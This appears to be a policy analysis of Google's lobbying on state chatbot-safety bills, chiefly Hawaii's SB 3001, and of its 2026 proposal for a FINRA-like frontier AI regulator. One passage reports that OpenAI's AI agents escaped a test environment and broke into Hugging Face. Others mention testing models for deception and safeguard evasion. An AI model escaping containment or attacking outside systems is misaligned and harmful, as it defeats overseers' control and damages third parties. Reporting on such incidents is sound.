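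The record on Hawaii's bill, SB 3001, gives the most detailed account of what Google wanted. Google representative Nahelani Parsons testified in support on 10 February 2026, in a set of submissions that includes the *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Parsons praised the bill for requiring chatbots to tell minors that they are not human, restricting sexual content, and banning points and similar rewards that keep children chatting. Parsons said that Google already had safeguards of this kind in Gemini and that legislation could set a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078* lists Google as a supporter, along with the state's Department of Education and three individuals.

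But Google also asked for amendments that would have narrowed the bill considerably:

- Chatbots would remind users that they were talking to a machine every three hours, instead of every hour.
- The law would not cover AI features inside other services, such as Gemini in Google Docs or the AI suggestions in Google Maps.
- It would not cover people who used a chatbot without an account.
- Legislators would delete a subsection that, in Google's view, let individuals sue.
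- Companies would have a year to prepare.

Some of these requests are reasonable. Google Maps shouldn't have to remind people that it isn't human every time it suggests a restaurant. Excluding people without accounts is more troubling, because a child could avoid the protections by not signing in. Google argued that companies could meet the requirements only for logged-in users. That is plausible for parental controls, but a chatbot can show a disclaimer or a suicide hotline number to anyone.

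Google defended the three-hour interval as consistent with laws in California and New York, and warned of "an unworkable patchwork". Here it was asking one state to follow others, a much milder remedy than federal preemption. In 2025 the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed California's chatbot law, SB 243, although Governing reported that the group preferred it to a rival bill.

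Parsons testified again on 4 March, in submissions published with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). By then the bill prohibited companies from using a minor's personal data for targeted advertising. Google proposed defining targeted advertising to exclude ads based on a user's activity within a company's own websites and apps. Many state privacy laws have a similar exclusion, but Google owns Search and YouTube, so the exclusion would exempt a great deal of its advertising from the ban.

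Trade associations were less supportive than Google. TechNet, a network of technology executives, told legislators that the bill had grown from a safety measure into a regulation of product design and data use. NetChoice argued that a ban on targeted advertising would hurt small operators more than large ones.

### The carve-out and who can sue

Critics objected most to the exemption for chatbots inside other services, which appeared in five of the six bills. By late March, Hawaii's version exempted any feature of an application that was not itself a conversational AI service. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit, said in testimony published with that of the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026) that Gemini and Meta AI would be exempt. His claim was too broad, since the exemption would not obviously have covered the separate Gemini app. Mick Tobin, co-founder of the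 Young People's Alliance, gave the better example of Snapchat, which places its chatbot, My AI, at the top of teenagers' chat lists. The company could have argued that My AI was merely a feature of a social media app.

Tobin suspected that companies such as Google were pushing the exemption across the country. Google asked for an exclusion of this kind in Hawaii in its February testimony, but the testimony doesn't show that Google drafted the other bills. Transformer concluded from the similar wording that someone had coordinated the bills to some extent. Google did not answer Transformer's questions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that counts Google as a member, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill, and that Google had simply been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators.

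The other major dispute was over enforcement. The most restrictive bills allowed only the state attorney general to act against a company. Businesses say private lawsuits encourage frivolous claims, while critics reply that attorneys general often lack the staff to investigate chatbots. Google had a direct interest in the question. A Florida mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide had sued Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company. The parties settled in January 2026, a month before Google asked Hawaii to remove what it saw as a right to sue. According to Jaisimha, technology companies had stayed neutral on private lawsuits in California, Oregon and Washington, whose chatbot laws all allow them.

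The bills also raised the question of how a company should know that a user is a child. Hawaii's bill applied its protections for minors when the operator had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age. Tobin wanted a lower threshold so that companies could not ignore obvious signs. Bagchi objected that even the bill's existing standard could push companies to verify ages or collect more data about everyone. A lower threshold would protect more children but leave users with somewhat less privacy.

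### What Hawaii passed

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), which Governor Josh Green signed as SB 3001 on 14 July 2026, gave Google much of what it wanted. It rules out private lawsuits under the act, applies only to users with an account or profile, and drops the earlier restriction on targeted advertising. However, the law took effect immediately, and legislators kept the hourly reminder for minors as an option, with a permanent disclaimer as the alternative.

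The act also drops the disputed exemption for features inside other services. It covers only an "AI companion", defined as a system that remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. My AI could now fall under the law if it does all three, but a general assistant such as Gemini might not, even as a separate app, if it rarely asks about a user's feelings unprompted. The definition may therefore exclude more products than the exemption that critics got removed.

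Tobin complained that the bill did too little to stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence. An earlier version had restricted such statements when made to minors, but the attorney general's department, not the industry, recommended deleting those restrictions because they were vague and might violate the First Amendment. Google had praised the bill for limiting romantic and human-like personas.

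The act also protects the developer of a model from liability when another company builds a companion on it. Aidgentic, a small company that builds AI tools for local businesses, had warned against putting the burden on firms like itself, arguing that the main safeguards are part of the underlying model, which only companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can change. Google's 2025 principle that responsibility should follow control supports Aidgentic's argument, at least where the model itself is at fault.

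Enforcement now depends on public agencies. Hawaii's consumer protection office had asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator, but the act provides no money.

The other states also moved quickly. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with such laws in June 2026, including Nebraska, although Transformer had expected the bill Google supported there to die in committee. In its June paper, Google called for federal rules on chatbots and minors similar to the Hawaii bill's, including disclaimers, self-harm protocols and a ban on gamified rewards. It did not say whether those rules should override state laws.

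### After the November 2026 elections

Congress passed no major AI law before the midterm elections, as *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) had predicted in September. Democrats then won both chambers. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) judged that the result upended Republican plans to preempt state AI and privacy laws.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 if every member votes. A law that preempts the states will therefore need both Democratic support and Trump's signature, which makes a bargain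 like the Obernolte-Trahan draft more likely than another bare moratorium.

Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and they won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Georgia and Iowa already have chatbot laws. In states where companies succeeded in leaving enforcement to the attorney general, they now have more reason to care who holds that office.

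Google does not appear to have said publicly how the elections affect its plans. Walker discussed its position with Frazier on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast on 28 July, more than three months before the vote. They talked about the federally supervised body that Google had proposed in June (Frazier and Walker, 2026).

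## The June 2026 proposal: a new body for frontier models, existing law for the rest

The federally supervised body that Walker discussed on the podcast comes from *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, a white paper Google released in June 2026. The paper proposes that this new body, a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), oversee the most capable models, because these could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. Less capable AI, which Google calls "widely-deployed AI", would stay mostly under existing law.

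The proposal's reliance on existing law continues Google's sectoral approach of 2023, but FARO departs from it. Google's hub-and-spoke plan put nobody in charge of a powerful model that no sector regulator had reason to inspect, and FARO would fill that gap. It would be a new regulator just for AI, which Google opposed when it rejected a "Department of AI", although FARO would be a private organisation.

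### How FARO would work

Google mainly compares the proposed body to FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay for it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and fines them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google also cites state bar associations and the organisation that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid. It describes such groups as private bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", subject to a government agency's veto.

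A company would become a member of FARO by developing a frontier model. At first, a model could qualify as frontier if training it took 10^26 calculations. Google considers this a poor measure of risk and wants NIST or FARO to replace it promptly with a test of what a model can do. Under that test, a model would qualify if it could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

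If FARO wrote that test, its members would help decide which of their competitors had to join. For this reason, Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would leave the decision to the supervising agency. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed a similar body in April, supports the general idea and adds many details missing from Google's paper.

FARO's board would have both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't say how many of each. The industry would fund FARO, allowing it to offer market salaries. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than federal pay. Google suggests that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department could supervise FARO, but doesn't choose one.

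Suppose Google builds a new version of Gemini that counts as a frontier model. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Google publishes a safety framework. It sets out levels of risk and the safeguards for each, explains how the company protects unreleased models from theft or tampering, and includes a plan for serious incidents.
2. Before releasing the model, Google attests to FARO that it has followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
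3. If the model advances the state of the art in a sensitive national security field, Google also gives the federal government early access.
4. Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether Google has kept to its framework.
5. Google can respond to the auditor's findings and submit a plan to correct any faults before the report becomes final. The final report goes to FARO in confidence.

The first audits would be "procedural" and would check whether Google had done what it promised, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Once FARO had approved technical standards, labs might have to submit the models themselves to "substantive" audits.

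Google would limit auditors to predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, to reduce the risk of leaks. It wants reports kept confidential because they could reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but hardly justifies hiding whether the company passed. Giving companies a chance to fix faults is also sensible, as long as the final report still records them. Google doesn't say that it would, and without that record FARO might never learn that a company repeatedly broke its own rules and corrected itself before the final report.

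### Voluntary or binding?

Walker (2026) described the audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, the 25 June post that introduced the paper. That is hard to reconcile with the comparison to FINRA, since a broker can't decline an inspection.

The paper is ambiguous about whether the scheme would be mandatory. Labs "could" hire auditors for the procedural stage, and later "could be required" to undergo substantive audits. This plausibly means the scheme would start as voluntary and become mandatory once standards exist. But Google gives no date or trigger for the change, and no penalty for a false attestation or for refusing to join. Thomas finds the same weakness across proposals of this kind, which give little detail about who checks compliance or what happens when a developer breaks the rules.

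Mandatory membership would require an act of Congress. Thomas thinks a statute would also have to make the rules binding and exempt the companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. Google addresses its proposal to "federal policymakers" and leaves open whether FARO needs a statute.

### What changed since March 2025

| Subject | March 2025 filing | June 2026 white paper |
|---|---|---|
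| Definition of a frontier model | None | 10^26 calculations at first, then a test of capabilities |
| Checks on frontier models | Voluntary government evaluations | Attestation before release and annual audits, overseen by FARO |
| Duties for developers | No binding ones | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| State law | Override laws that affect frontier models | Federal government as "lead jurisdiction" on national security |
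| Misuse by users | Developers not responsible | No position |
| Other countries | Accept American test results | Accept FARO's verification |

The most important change concerns checks before release. In 2025 Google said governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. A year later it wanted a body, FARO, that would verify safety practices before a frontier model reached the American market. The safety frameworks would also cover how a company guards a model it has not released, which weakens any argument that FARO would check releases and leave development alone.

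Google attributes the need for new safeguards to recent advances in models' cybersecurity and biology capabilities. The federal government's recent actions probably mattered as well, since companies can plan around a regulator's written rules more easily than an overnight order. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 under similar pressure. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

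The paper is much vaguer about state law than the filing is. It never uses the word "preemption". It calls for a "unified framework" for frontier safety and says that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on issues important to national security. Under that wording, Congress could make FARO's rules the only ones for frontier models, or it could let California keep enforcing SB 53 alongside them.

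Google's own comparisons offer precedents for both state authority and federal limits on it. States still license brokers and prosecute fraud, but a 1996 federal law bars them from adding their own capital and record-keeping requirements. State courts oversee bar associations. Even if Congress said nothing about preemption, a court might decide that a state rule conflicted with a federally approved FARO rule. Google could therefore get part of the preemption it wanted in 2025 without explicitly asking for it.

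### Existing law, with exceptions

For widely deployed AI, Google repeats Walker's 2024 case for relying on existing law. Employment law would still govern a hiring tool, for example. Google favours "meaningful human oversight in critical employment decisions" but doesn't ask for a law requiring it. The proposal also leaves out the duties for high-risk systems that were in the 2023 white paper.

The paper does propose new federal mandates in a few areas, and the longest list concerns chatbots and minors. Platforms would need disclaimers and self-harm protocols, could not use gamified rewards, and would have to filter out sexual or romantic content and avoid promoting emotional dependency.

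Google also wants Congress to require AI-generated media to carry watermarks and tamper-resistant data about its origin. Google would have a head start in complying, because the proposal names its own watermark, SynthID, and the C2PA standard, which it helped develop. The requirement still has merit, because a watermark is useful only if many companies embed one and many platforms can read it. Google warns against relying on visible labels alone, since people may assume that unlabeled media is real.

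A watermarking mandate would apply to generative AI services in every industry, like the EU AI Act's requirement for machine-readable marking of synthetic content. Google seems to accept cross-industry rules when they are narrow and concern what a system produces.

### Hassabis's stricter version

On 14 July, less than three weeks after Walker's post, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Axios called a personal manifesto. His proposal also uses FINRA as its model, but it would give the new body considerably more power than Google's paper would.

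Under Hassabis's plan, labs would share each frontier model with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover cyber and biological threats, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. In time the body would write secret tests of its own, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading labs.

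In Google's paper, by contrast, a company vouches for its own model before release, and outside auditors examine models only later. Commentators have sometimes merged the two plans. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the 30-day review as Google's proposal, but it appears only in Hassabis's essay. Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory, so the essay is good evidence of what he would accept, but it doesn't commit Google.

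*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the plan thoughtful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads a safety research group, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a precise roadmap to mandatory ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further than Hassabis. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he wanted a federal agency with the power, from the first day, to block a model's release.

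### Would the companies control their regulator?

Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than full compliance. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, found at least 13 that deserved the label.

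Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but would use only outside money to define what counts as "safe". They would also tie funding to guaranteed access, because each lab now decides what evaluators may see.

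Thomas relies more on the design of the board. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and he wants a similar public majority for AI, with a supervisor that can step in if the body fails to act. He would fund the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would reduce any single developer's influence over its budget. He also expects rivals to want each other inspected. That seems right for rules that burden one company more than another, but less so for rules they would all like to avoid.

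Even FINRA's public majority may not last. In November 2026, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. If Congress wants an independent majority for FARO, writing one into the statute would be safer.

In their July interview, Kevin Frazier raised the worry about capture with Walker, asking whether FARO might protect big technology companies from competition, or turn into a slow bureaucracy as the SEC's control over FINRA tightened. Walker called these the right questions and said the designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives. He then returned to his main argument that only people at the cutting edge can keep standards up to date. This is a good reason to hire industry experts, but it doesn't explain why the industry needs seats on the board.

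Frazier also asked whether FARO went far enough. That month OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and some people in Washington were discussing a "kill switch". Walker answered that FARO would complement classified government testing, and that the aim was to build models safe enough that nobody would reach the "break glass" moment.

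### The constitutional limits

In his introduction, Frazier asked whether FARO would be constitutional, but he and Walker never discussed it. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't simply hand government power to a private group. A private body's rules can take effect only if a government agency approves them. According to Thomas, some courts have suggested that the agency must also be able to rewrite the rules.

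In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a new private horse racing regulator because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the regulator's rules but not modify them. Congress then gave the commission the power to modify them. Google's paper mentions only supervision and an "ultimate veto", which might not satisfy a court that applied the same reasoning. Enforcement raises the same problem, so Thomas would let the supervising agency act directly against developers and hear appeals.

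Giving the agency more control creates a different risk, that the White House could influence FARO through it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, concludes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that any federal supervisor would answer to the White House. Gadinis prefers the accounting model of outside auditors and a private standards board whose members give up their ties to the industry. Thomas hopes that a board the president can't dismiss would keep FARO independent, but that protection weakens as an agency gains more freedom to rewrite FARO's rules.

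### Which harms get a regulator

Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects to the central division in Google's paper. A new institution would handle cyberattacks and biological weapons, while everyday harms would stay under older laws that focus on a specific act, an injured person and someone responsible. Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, gives the example of a workplace where software ranks applicants, assigns shifts and recommends dismissals. Each decision may be lawful and fairly minor, but together they change how much power managers have over workers.

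Walker answered on the podcast that questions such as children's safety and the future of work are fairly traditional, and that lawmakers can update existing rules without starting again. The paper's proposed mandates on chatbots show that Google will accept new duties where it sees a gap, but the paper contains nothing comparable on hiring or management software.

The division also leaves out some frontier risks. Google's capability test covers cyberattacks and weapons, but not models that deceive their developers or resist human control. Google DeepMind's own safety framework and Hassabis's essay both address loss of control.

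### What became of the White House plan

In March, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. In June, Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their top models for vetting. He had cancelled an earlier signing event because he feared the text would slow American companies, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

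A private regulator seemed to avoid the objection to a new agency. In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering one (republished by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the new body would report to the SEC. By September, Gadinis described a version that would report to a Treasury official.

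The administration had circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but in late August The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled. On 14 September, as Gadinis recounts, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The next day OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google,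 OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undefined. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

This body would lack the federal supervision that Google had presented in June as the safeguard against self-regulation. It would exercise no government power, so it would avoid the nondelegation problem but couldn't compel a competitor to join or displace a state law. Unless Congress acts, Google will have to follow the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, whatever standards the three companies agree on.
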